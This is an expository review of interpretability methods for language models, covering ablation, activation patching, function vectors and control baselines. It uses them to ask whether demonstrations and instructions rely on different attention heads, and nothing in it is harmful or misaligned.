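# Control experiments for separating demonstration and instruction information in the components of language models

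## Demonstrations, instructions and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one piece at a time. A user can tell it what to do by giving it demonstrations or an instruction. A demonstration is an example input together with its output. A prompt with demonstrations might list some countries with their capitals (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris) and then stop after "Egypt". An instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", describes the task and is followed by the word "Egypt". A capable model continues with "Cairo" in both cases.

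*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) introduces its study with this pair of prompts, which share only the final query. The model might represent the task the same way both times, reducing the examples and the description to one internal signal that amounts to "name the capital" and computing the rest from there. Or the two prompts might work through separate parts of the network that happen to produce the same word. The difference has some practical importance. Monitoring a model's current task from its internal state would be easier if there were one state to look for. People also often put examples and a description into the same prompt, which makes more sense if each contributes something the other lacks.

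The output is "Cairo" either way, so researchers cannot settle the question from the output alone. They therefore change something inside the network and observe the effect on the answer.

### What a transformer is made of

The models in these experiments are transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer contains several attention heads, which operate in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which further transforms the list at each position. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

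Much of the later work relies on a picture from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step for one layer as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

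where h(ℓ) is the residual stream at the last token after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of that layer's MLP, and a(ℓ,j) is the output of the layer's head number j, out of J heads. If one applies the formula layer by layer, the stream at any depth comes out as the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, stresses that this decomposition is exact. In GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use as a test bench, the stream has 768 numbers per token and 144 heads write to it, twelve in each of twelve layers.

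The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove one head's term, or replace it with another, without changing what the other heads in that layer add. This makes experiments on single heads possible. But the layer's own MLP, which usually comes after the heads, takes the altered sum as input, and so do all later layers. Their responses are far from additive, so removing a head can change the answer more or less than it would if the effects were additive.

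This literature focuses mostly on attention heads because they can move information between token positions. A head reads from the residual stream at some positions and writes to it at another, while an MLP operates only on its own position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. In the capitals example, the information about the task is at earlier tokens ("Tokyo" and "Santiago" in one prompt, "capital city" in the other), but the prediction comes from the last token. Only heads can bring the information there, which is why Todd and colleagues restrict their search to them.

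In-context learning means performing a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights. Researchers first studied it with demonstrations, and Davidson and colleagues also use the term for instructions. How well a model learns from each kind of prompt depends on its training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many then train it further to follow instructions, which produces a post-trained model. This further training can use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization (which uses judgements about which of two answers is better) or reinforcement learning. According to Davidson and colleagues, base models can already learn from demonstrations, but following instructions requires post-training. This difference is a reason to suspect that the two abilities rely on partly different mechanisms.

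### Removing, replacing and adding

In ablation, the simplest intervention, the researcher removes a component's contribution and measures what the model loses. If the model can no longer name capitals, it needed the component, at least in that setting. The researcher can set the component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning for a head. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, setting its output to zero removes that vector from the residual stream, and later layers may never have received such a stream in training.

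Even an operation as simple as zeroing a head can be coded incorrectly. The usual software computes a result for every head, then applies one matrix that mixes all the results into the coordinates of the residual stream. Zeroing a head-sized slice after the mixing removes a little of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports this mistake in existing code and measures its effect in GPT-2 small. The faulty effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

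Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on another prompt. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in", save a component's output, and insert it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component passes on information about which landmark the prompt names. Experiments on task information use a prompt that specifies the task and a matched prompt without that information, called the uninformative baseline. Patching from the informative prompt into the baseline tests whether a component's output is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the component's output on the informative prompt is needed to maintain the behaviour.

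These two tests can give different results for the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case. Suppose that a later component works only if heads A and B both deliver the right signal. Inserting A's informative output into the baseline run has no effect, because B still delivers the wrong signal, but spoiling A in the informative run breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and spoiling A alone does no harm. This redundancy occurs in real models, where some "backup" heads partly replace the usual ones when an experimenter disables them. In one earlier measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the ablation made the original component look much less important than it was.

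A patch also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" will reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that represent that the answer should be a country, since that holds for both prompts. The choice of baseline therefore determines what an experiment on demonstrations or instructions can find. For instance, shuffling the labels among the examples keeps the format of a list of pairs but destroys the relation between country and capital.

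The remaining method is to add a vector to the residual stream and see whether the model starts doing a task that nothing in the prompt calls for. Todd and colleagues first averaged the residual stream at the last token of prompts that demonstrate antonyms. They added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, while it processed a single word with no examples, and the model produced the word's opposite 24.3 per cent of the time. A more selective vector, the function vector, works better. It is the sum of the average outputs of the few heads that score highest for their causal effect. Adding it raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent over six tasks, including the country-capital task. The test included only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. The function vector worked much less well in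 late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers rather than simply containing the answer.

Success here means that the vector can induce the task elsewhere. Ablation is still needed to test whether the model depends on that vector when it reads an ordinary prompt.

### Why a drop in accuracy needs something to compare it with

Suppose a researcher removes twenty heads and accuracy on the capitals task falls from 90 to 50 per cent. These heads may carry information about the task, but they might equally help the model track word order or detect that an answer is due. Removing any twenty heads might also reduce accuracy by as much.

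The obvious remedy is to remove other heads as well. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested two groups of heads selected for different properties. It compared each group with an equal number of random heads from outside both groups and repeated the draw five times. Random heads are still an imperfect comparison if the selected heads cluster at a certain depth, because removing heads at some depths may do more damage than at others. The heads of interest in *Thought Anchors* (2025) were more common in late layers, so its control ablation removed as many other heads from each layer as the main ablation did.

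Huang used half of the examples to choose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most damaged a simple copying task, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third, compared with 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The five heads clearly matter for copying, but it is less clear whether their effect is specific to it. When Huang subtracted the damage that the same removals did to an arithmetic task, the evidence that these heads mattered more than random ones was weak (p = 0.078), and it was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

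Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They worked with six tasks and five models, and for each task they collected the highest-scoring heads and MLPs, the task's "circuit". On most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under one scoring method, and by 5.4 points more under another. I would not apply these figures directly to attention heads, because MLPs made up much of the overlap. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs. The result still matters for experimental design, because the model may use a set of components for nearly everything even when removing them does clearly more harm than removing a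 random set.

What the random control lacks is a second task.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced this difficulty with brain injuries, and language model researchers have adopted their terms. In a single dissociation, one intervention harms ability A and spares ability B, or harms A clearly more than B. In a double dissociation, a second intervention also harms B more than A. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

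With invented numbers, an experiment on the two kinds of prompt might come out like this:

| Heads removed | Accuracy with demonstrations | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| Group A | 40% | 80% |
| Group B | 85% | 35% |
| Random heads, same number and layers | 87% | 82% |

The row for group B rules out the explanation that demonstrations are simply the more fragile form of prompt, so that any comparable damage would show up there first. The result for group A could not rule this out alone, because it is only a single dissociation: removing group A ruins performance from demonstrations and hardly affects performance from instructions.

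*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a paper in experimental psychology, gives the reasoning as a short proof. We assume that both accuracies depend on a single quantity, such as the general health of the network, and that neither ever falls when this quantity rises. From group A to group B, accuracy with demonstrations rises from 40 to 85 per cent, so the quantity must have risen. Accuracy with an instruction falls from 80 to 35 per cent, so the quantity must also have fallen. This is a contradiction, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

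The argument works only if the scores cross in this way, which is a stricter condition than the definition. Suppose removing group A lowered the score by 20 points with demonstrations and 10 with an instruction, while removing group B lowered it by 30 and 40. Removing each group would harm a different ability more, as the definition requires. But removing group B would do more damage in both cases, so a single quantity could still explain all four drops.

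Deciding whether a task was spared also requires a control group. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* calls a dissociation "classical" when a patient falls below the control group on only one task, and "strong" when the patient falls below it on both but by clearly different amounts. In the table, removing group A lowers accuracy with an instruction by five points, and removing random heads lowers it by three. Whether the two extra points are real depends on how much the random draws vary, so we can't tell which kind of dissociation this is without them. Accuracy is also an awkward measure here. Huang's model scored 0.0 per cent on arithmetic and 99.5 per cent on copying. A score of zero cannot fall, and a model near the top can lose much of its confidence without changing a single answer. A base model that barely follows instructions will therefore seem to lose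 little when an experimenter removes heads, and this floor effect can look like a dissociation. The log-probability of the correct answer still changes at both extremes.

Real models do not always show a clean separation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports overlapping damage in two of four models when it removes heads that copy tokens or heads that copy concepts. Even a clean separation does not prove that the network contains two self-contained modules, because distributed networks can also produce double dissociations, as *Systemic neuropsychology* points out.

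### Different heads, different information, different mechanisms

"The model handles demonstrations and instructions differently" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that demonstrations and instructions involve different heads. Researchers can support it by ranking the heads by their causal effect under each kind of prompt and comparing the lists. Davidson and colleagues find that the lists are mostly distinct, though some heads appear on both.

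Different heads can carry the same information. For example, one head might gather evidence from "Tokyo" and "Santiago" and another might respond to the words "capital city", but if both add the same vector to the residual stream at the last token, later layers receive the same input from each. A single head can also write one vector after examples and a different one after a description. To tell these cases apart, researchers must look at what the heads write or test whether the two outputs together achieve more than either alone. Davidson and colleagues tested this by adding a demonstration function vector and an instruction function vector at once, and accuracy generally rose above what either vector achieved by itself. They read this as a sign that the vectors carry different information, with the reservation that adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models and tests,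 so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention.

A claim about mechanisms goes further, because a mechanism is the way the model gets from the prompt to the answer. In the imaginary case above, the model extracts the task by two different routes but carries it out by a single route, so it would be wrong to say simply that the mechanisms are the same or that they are different. Lists of heads are poor evidence of whether mechanisms match. Two sets of heads may perform the same operation in different places. Li and Subramani also dispute earlier work that inferred a shared procedure from shared heads, because the model may need those components for every task.

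Huang ranks causal claims on five levels, from correlation through decodability (the information can be read from a component's output), intervention effect and specific causal contribution to mechanistic role. He places his own five heads on the third level, intervention effect, despite their large advantage over both control groups. Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation of the task with their methods, but they say they cannot prove that none exists.

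## Shuffled labels as a control for finding demonstration heads

The quality of a function vector depends on the attention heads it is built from. Todd and colleagues choose these heads by patching activations from correct few-shot prompts (prompts with a handful of demonstrations) into prompts with shuffled labels, which serve as the uninformative baseline.

### Scoring a single head

The procedure begins with 100 correct prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly. Todd and colleagues record the output of every head at the last token and average it over the prompts:

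ā(ℓ,j) = (1/|P|) × Σ a(ℓ,j)(p), summed over all prompts p in P

Here P is the set of correct prompts for the task, and a(ℓ,j)(p) is the output of head j in layer ℓ on prompt p. The queries differ between prompts, so information specific to one query, such as Egypt or Peru, should largely average out, while information common to the prompts remains. Averaging therefore favours heads that encode the task over heads that encode the answer to a particular query.

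Next come the baseline prompts, 25 per task. Researchers call the outputs in the demonstrations "labels", and here Todd and colleagues shuffle them. A shuffled prompt might pair Japan with Paris, Chile with Tokyo and France with Santiago before it asks about Egypt. They run the model on this prompt once as it stands. Then they run it again and replace one head's output at the last token with that head's average from the correct prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the difference this makes to the correct answer:

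CIE(ℓ,j) = f(p̃ with a(ℓ,j) := ā(ℓ,j))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where p̃ is the shuffled prompt and f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y.

Suppose, for example, that the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.20 after the shuffled prompt. Replacing head A's output with its average output raises the probability to 0.27, so head A has a CIE of 0.07. The same replacement for head B leaves the probability at 0.20, a CIE of zero, and for head C it lowers the probability to 0.18, a CIE of −0.02. If head A raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.50 to 0.53 on another shuffled prompt, its mean CIE over the two prompts is 0.05.

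Todd and colleagues repeat this for every head, average over the shuffled prompts of each task, and then average over tasks:

AIE(ℓ,j) = (1/|T|) × Σ (mean CIE of the head on task t), summed over all tasks t in T

AIE stands for average indirect effect. The GPT-J experiments used 18 tasks, and on each the model does better with ten examples than it would by always guessing the most common label.

The highest AIE of any head was roughly 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter one. No single head comes close to restoring the task on average, so the method's claim has to be about a group of heads.

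### From scores to a vector

The group is the heads with the highest AIE: 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. The cut-off is a practical choice, since in GPT-J the benefit of adding more heads began to level off at about ten for most tasks, though some tasks continued to gain. The chosen heads sit mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the labels in the demonstrations. Three of the ten in GPT-J are also induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Several of the others show no such pattern on repeated random text, so the method does not select only copying heads.

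In symbols, the function vector for a task is

v = Σ ā(ℓ,j), summed over the selected heads

The list of heads is the same for every task and only the averages change. To test the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, so that h(ℓ) becomes h(ℓ) + v, usually about a third of the way through the layers. These were the results over six tasks:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
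|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test leaves out queries that the model gets wrong with ten good examples, so a vector that fully replaced those examples would score 100 per cent. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J with the vector scored 80.4 per cent after shuffled examples and 46.1 per cent with no examples.

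The vector also works in prompts very different from those it was extracted from. After "When you think of" and a country's name, GPT-J names the capital within ten tokens 7.4 per cent of the time without the country-capital vector and 72.4 per cent of the time with it. The vector favours the correct capital over others. For Syria, it raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 and that of "London" by 2.2.

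### What later work found with the same procedure

Other researchers have since applied the search to more tasks and newer models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads with shuffled labels on 37 tasks, using 100 prompts per task. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) varies the number of demonstrations from four to ten in Llama 2 (7B) and reports consistent heads for each task, which suggests that the list does not depend on using ten examples. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find between 20 and 70 such heads in each of six models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. Davidson and colleagues keep shuffled labels as the baseline for demonstrations but need a different baseline for instructions, which have no labels to shuffle.

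*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also shuffles the labels, in prompts that label words as nouns, verbs or adverbs. But it patches in each head's output from the correctly labelled version of the same prompt, with the same query, whereas Todd and colleagues patch in its average output over many prompts. A head that carries only the answer to that one query can therefore score well. The heads that mattered most were again in early and middle layers, but I would not treat the two kinds of score as interchangeable.

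All of these works use the shuffled-label control. Their agreement shows that the search gives usable results in many settings, but it can't show whether the control misses anything, because all of their results would have the same gap.

### What shuffling leaves in the prompt

Shuffling the labels preserves the format and two clues to the task. The inputs are still countries, and the labels are still capital cities.

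A head can have a CIE close to zero even if the model depends on it heavily. For example, a head might pass on only the information that the answer is a capital city. The labels provide this information in both versions of the prompt, so the head's output is nearly the same in both, and replacing one output with the other changes almost nothing. A low CIE therefore means that the head adds little to what the shuffled prompt already provides when every other head still responds to the shuffled prompt.

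In the table above, GPT-J answers 5.5 per cent of the queries correctly with no examples and 39.1 per cent after examples with shuffled labels. The shuffled prompt therefore closes more than a third of the gap to a perfect score before any patching, and the search is unlikely to find the heads responsible for that part of the improvement.

Chance accounts for a little of this. Randomly reordering ten different labels leaves one of them with its original input on average. The problem is larger with only two labels. Todd and colleagues' task collection includes film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and if the two labels are equally common, about half of the pairs will still be correct after a shuffle.

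Unlike a prompt without examples, a shuffled prompt contains false evidence, such as Paris given as the answer for Japan. A head might have a high CIE partly because its average output counteracts these wrong pairs, and the score alone can't distinguish this effect from supplying the task. Prompts with no examples are a useful second test because they contain nothing to counteract, and the vector still works on them.

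Todd and colleagues use the control only to choose heads. They then add each chosen head's whole average output to the function vector, including anything the head would also have produced after shuffled labels. The vector can therefore contain a lot of information about the set of possible answers. When they passed the country-capital vector through the model's final step, which turns numbers into word probabilities, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid.

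To find out whether such words explain the effect, they built substitute vectors that favour the same words to the same degree. A substitute that matched the top 100 words scored 58.1 per cent on capitals, against 83.2 for the real vector, but only 4.8 per cent on antonyms, against 48.2. Matching the entire vocabulary raised the antonym score to 39.6 per cent but lowered the capitals score to 29.0. In all six tasks, the substitutes scored lower than the real vector. The possible answers seem to be part of what the vector carries, and how large a part seems to vary by task.

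### How much the leftovers matter to behaviour

Two earlier behavioural studies examined what a model can do with wrongly labelled demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of getting an answer, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They replaced every demonstration's label with a random one from the same set, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

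They then damaged the other ingredients separately:

- Random sentences from an outside corpus in place of the input texts cost 3 to 16 points in most settings.
- Random English words in place of the labels cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. When it instead judged how well each label predicted the input, the loss was at most 2 points.
- Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, left the model about as badly off as no demonstrations, or worse.

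So in these tasks, the parts of the prompt that shuffling preserves often matter more than the part it destroys. There are exceptions to the averages. GPT-J, which Todd and colleagues later examined most closely, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, and almost 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases when the labels were random. Min and colleagues also left open whether their result extends to tasks where the model generates an answer freely. Naming capitals is such a task, and the results for GPT-J suggest that correct pairs matter much more there.

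Min and colleagues also conjecture that demonstrations and instructions largely serve the same function, prompting the model to recover an ability it already has. Even if they are right about the model's behaviour, demonstrations and instructions may still rely on different heads.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two abilities that Min's experiments run together. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and labels, without using the way they are paired. Formally, a model that relies on it alone satisfies

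p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

where x is the query and y the answer: knowing which label belongs to which input makes no difference. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels. They measured learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigning them for every prompt, and removing any wording that described the task. If "3" stands for a positive review in one prompt and "0" does in the next, the model can learn what each label means only from the pairs in the prompt. Pan and colleagues compared both conditions to ordinary prompts with correct labels on 16 classification datasets and three model families.

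With random labels, performance stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steeply. After only 16 examples with these symbols, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their performance with correct, natural labels.

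Shuffling the labels removes a different share of performance in different models. With few examples, small models did almost as well with random labels as with correct ones, so a search for demonstration heads based on that difference would find little. The difference grows with model size, so a comparison of demonstration heads in a small and a large model partly reflects how much each model uses the input-label pairs at all.

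The capitals task doesn't fit the definition of task learning, so "task-learning heads" would be the wrong name for the heads with a high CIE. The model learned before the prompt that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. The correct pairs confirm which familiar relation the user has in mind, so the model is neither recognizing the task without correct pairs nor learning a new mapping. Pan and colleagues allow that apparent learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pairs to concepts from its training. Later work has looked for heads specific to each ability.

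### What each demonstration contributes

The average over 100 prompts also hides how the demonstrations in any one prompt combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore compute a function vector for each prompt separately, as the sum of the selected heads' outputs at its last token. They then block attention so that the last token can read only one demonstration and the query, and they record the vector again. This gives one smaller vector v(i) for each demonstration, and they ask whether the full vector is roughly a weighted sum of these:

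v ≈ w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + … + w(n)v(n)

The weights depend on a demonstration's position and must be the same across a batch of prompts, so the fit can't adapt to individual prompts. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the fit was still close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the predicted and actual vectors (1 means they point the same way). The predicted vectors also recovered most of the actual vectors' ability to induce the task.

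Part of this closeness arises because demonstrations of the same task produce similar vectors. When Wang and colleagues took the smaller vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity often still reached 0.80 to 0.85. When they scrambled the directions of the vectors, it dropped to nearly zero. The specific examples in a prompt therefore add a real but fairly modest amount to the similarity that any examples of the task would produce.

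A further ablation sets attention to zero between different demonstrations and between the demonstrations and the query. Each demonstration can still attend within itself, and the last token can still attend to the whole prompt. The weighted sum remained a good approximation under this ablation, but the weights changed.

The change is clearest with ambiguous examples. In a task that turns present-tense verbs into the past tense, "let: let" is a correct pair but also fits plain copying, whereas "make: made" does not. Wang and colleagues built prompts of five examples with unambiguous pairs in second and fourth place. Those two pairs had 52 per cent of the total weight when the examples were isolated and 89 per cent in the intact model. In prompts of ten examples, three of them unambiguous, the share of the selected heads' attention that went to the unambiguous ones rose from 32 to 61 per cent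 when the examples could attend to one another.

This contact between examples could improve the function vector in two ways. It could change where the heads look (routing) or what they pick up there (content). Wang and colleagues tested the four combinations of routing and content from the isolated and intact runs. If F(r,c) is the accuracy that the resulting vector achieves, with 1 for intact and 0 for isolated, the contribution of routing is

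½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

which is the average gain from intact routing with each kind of content. On ambiguous tasks this gain was at least 0.05 in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design. The equivalent figure for content was 56. On ordinary tasks such as naming capitals, neither reached 0.05 in 48 of 90 combinations, so contact between the examples often makes little difference there.

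Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why wrong labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. The model could give less weight to uninformative examples and average out some of the remaining noise. However, the tasks Wang and colleagues used are simple mappings from one word or name to another.

Their ablation also shows that the search for demonstration heads can miss heads that carry information from one example to another. These heads do this at earlier tokens, but the search replaces outputs only at the last token. Their effect at earlier tokens therefore adds nothing to their CIE, however much the model needs it to resolve an ambiguous prompt.

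## Matched meaningless instructions and the overlap between the two groups of heads

Davidson and colleagues make an instruction uninformative by replacing it with a text that is about as long and about as predictable to the model, but does not describe the task. They cannot shuffle labels, because an instruction has none. Deleting the instruction would also shorten the prompt, and some heads might respond to that rather than to the missing task. Otherwise they score the heads as Todd and colleagues do, by inserting each head's average output from informative prompts into uninformative ones.

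### Writing the instructions

The method needs several instructions for each task, because an average over a single wording would reflect the peculiarities of that wording. Davidson and colleagues showed examples of each task to Llama 3.1 405B and asked it to work out the task and write ten prompts for a smaller model. They did this 20 times per task, which gave about 200 candidates before they removed duplicates. They ran this process once with a limit of ten words per instruction and once without a limit. The short instructions have at most 16 tokens, and most of the long ones have at most 64.

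The candidate instructions vary in quality. For the capitals task, they include "Map country names to their capitals" but also the vaguer "Identify the administrative center". In another task, the model must pick the only one of five words that does not name a physical object, but one candidate asks for a verb and another for an adverb or adjective. Davidson and colleagues kept the five instructions that gave each model its highest accuracy on the training part of the data.

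### Three kinds of meaningless text

They built three baselines: random tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles, and instructions for other tasks. These are examples for two of the short instructions:

| Baseline | In place of "Country to capital city correlation" | In place of "Spanish equivalent for this English term" |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | "ields Plug AD Allman" | "peach atmospheric resistance higher notice environmental" |
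| Wikipedia text | "A major German defensive position" | "However , the rapid advances made" |
| Instruction for another task | "Create a plural from this" | "Convert English term to German equivalent" |

To generate random tokens, Davidson and colleagues go through the instruction one token at a time. They note the probability that the model gives to each token, then look for a token that is about equally likely at the same point in the new text:

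log P(w̃(l) | w̃(1), …, w̃(l−1)) ≈ log P(w(l) | w(1), …, w(l−1))

Here w(l) is the l-th token of the instruction and w̃(l) is its replacement. The researchers first accept any token whose log-probability is within 0.1 of the target, a difference of roughly 10 per cent in probability. If no token qualifies, they widen the range in steps of 0.1 until at least one does. They then pick at random from the qualifying tokens. The result is mostly gibberish, but the model assigns it about the same probability as the instruction.

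For the Wikipedia baseline, they computed the log-probability of about 65,000 text fragments under each model. For each instruction, they took at least 100 fragments of the same or nearly the same length and chose those whose total log-probability was closest to the instruction's. They selected instructions for other tasks in the same way. Both baselines match the instruction only in total log-probability, so a fragment may contain one very surprising word where the instruction contains several mildly surprising ones.

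Matching the replacement text to the instruction helps keep effects of length or surprise from being mistaken for evidence about the task. If the replacement were much longer or stranger, a head that responds to those properties would behave differently in the two prompts, which could distort its score.

### Whether there is a task, and which one

An instruction indicates both that there is a task and what the task is. "Create a plural from this" indicates the wrong task, but it still indicates that there is one. Suppose a head signals only that the prompt contains an instruction. Its output will be much the same after "Create a plural from this" as after a real instruction about capitals, so replacing that output with the head's average output after real instructions will hardly change the probability of "Cairo". The same replacement could raise that probability after "A major German defensive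 position", which isn't an instruction. A head that signals "capital city" could raise it with any of the three baselines.

Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that instructions for other tasks help find heads that carry information about the specific task, while random tokens and Wikipedia text help find heads that register a task in general. A high score with random tokens or Wikipedia text could reflect either kind of information, so the scores have to be compared across baselines. For example, a hypothetical head that scores 0.02 with random tokens and Wikipedia text probably signals that there is a task if it scores zero with other instructions, but which task it is if it scores 0.02 with those too. Davidson and colleagues propose such comparisons for future work, but in their main results they average the scores over the baselines, which mixes the two kinds of information.

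The baselines don't separate them perfectly either. Every prompt ends with the query between "Q:" and "A:", so even gibberish is followed by something that looks like a question. An instruction for another task also sometimes fits the task at hand. For example, one published baseline for the task of finding the word that is not an object is "Find the odd one out among these words", which describes that task well. The procedure excludes only instructions written for the same task, but some tasks are closely related, such as choosing the first of three words and choosing the first of five. When the baseline already specifies the task, heads that carry the task will score too low.

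Some of the difference between the two lists of heads may come from their different baselines. Shuffled labels still show the possible answers, whereas the meaningless instructions usually give no hint of them. A head that passes on only the type of answer could therefore score well with instructions and close to zero with demonstrations, even if it has the same function in both cases.

### Models, tasks and settings

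Davidson and colleagues tested 12 models with one to eight billion parameters. Eight are Llama models, in four pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. The other four are the base version and three successive post-trained versions of OLMo 2. The main results are for two of the Llama pairs, Llama 3.2 (3B) and Llama 3.1 (8B).

The 50 tasks come from Todd and colleagues' collection. Davidson and colleagues left out six classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, because examples show which labels the model should use and the generated instructions often did not. Of the remaining tasks, 24 ask the model to pick one item from a list of three or five words, so the set is less varied than the number suggests. The lack of variety matters because all the tasks share one list of heads for each kind of prompt. A head that is important for capitals with both kinds of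 prompt, but for little else, may not appear on either list.

They ran every model on every task under six conditions, one for each combination of instruction length and baseline. Each condition used 100 informative prompts (20 for each of the five instructions) to compute the average outputs and 25 uninformative prompts to compute the scores. They averaged the scores over the six conditions and took the 20 highest-scoring heads as the instruction heads. They also repeated Todd and colleagues' search on the same models and data splits to obtain 20 demonstration heads.

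### How well an instruction function vector works

Before comparing the lists, it helps to know whether the instruction heads carry enough of the task to induce it. Davidson and colleagues added the instruction function vector to prompts that contained only the query, about a third of the way through the layers. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. The following table gives the accuracies without any vector, for comparison:

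| Model | Query only | Five best instructions | Ten shuffled examples | Ten correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), base | 15% | 71% | 15% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), post-trained | 11% | 83% | 19% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), base | 13% | 77% | 20% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), post-trained | 8% | 85% | 18% | 85% |

A post-trained Llama model that reaches 50 per cent with the vector recovers a little over half of what the written instructions achieve. Davidson and colleagues were surprised that 20 heads could recover so much. They had expected a representation too diffuse for a few heads to capture, because people can word an instruction in so many ways.

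The instruction vector worked much better in post-trained models, and it did poorly in the base 8B model, partly because of the layer where it was added. Davidson and colleagues added every vector at a fixed depth (layer 11 in the 8B models), but the base model's instruction vector worked best at layer 15. In the post-trained version, both kinds of vector worked best at layer 14. Choosing the best layer for each model raised the accuracies but didn't change the overall pattern.

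Demonstration vectors reached higher accuracy than instruction vectors, but the two tests were not equally hard. Davidson and colleagues tested demonstration vectors on prompts with shuffled examples, the same kind they had used to select the heads. They tested instruction vectors on prompts with no instruction, but had selected those heads using prompts with a meaningless one. When they swapped the tests, both kinds of vector did worse, and the instruction vectors lost more accuracy.

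How a researcher builds the vector also affects its accuracy. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) used Davidson and colleagues' instructions and three post-trained models, two from the Llama family. They put each head's average output back in that head's own place, instead of adding the sum of the heads' outputs at one layer. This improved accuracy in every comparison, by up to 15.6 percentage points. A figure of 50 per cent may therefore understate what a small group of heads can do.

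### Seven shared heads, or four

Seven of the 20 instruction heads are also demonstration heads in both versions of the 3B model, and only four are in both versions of the 8B model. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt rely on mostly distinct heads. The counts are consistent with this, since 65 per cent of each list is absent from the other in the 3B model and 80 per cent in the 8B model.

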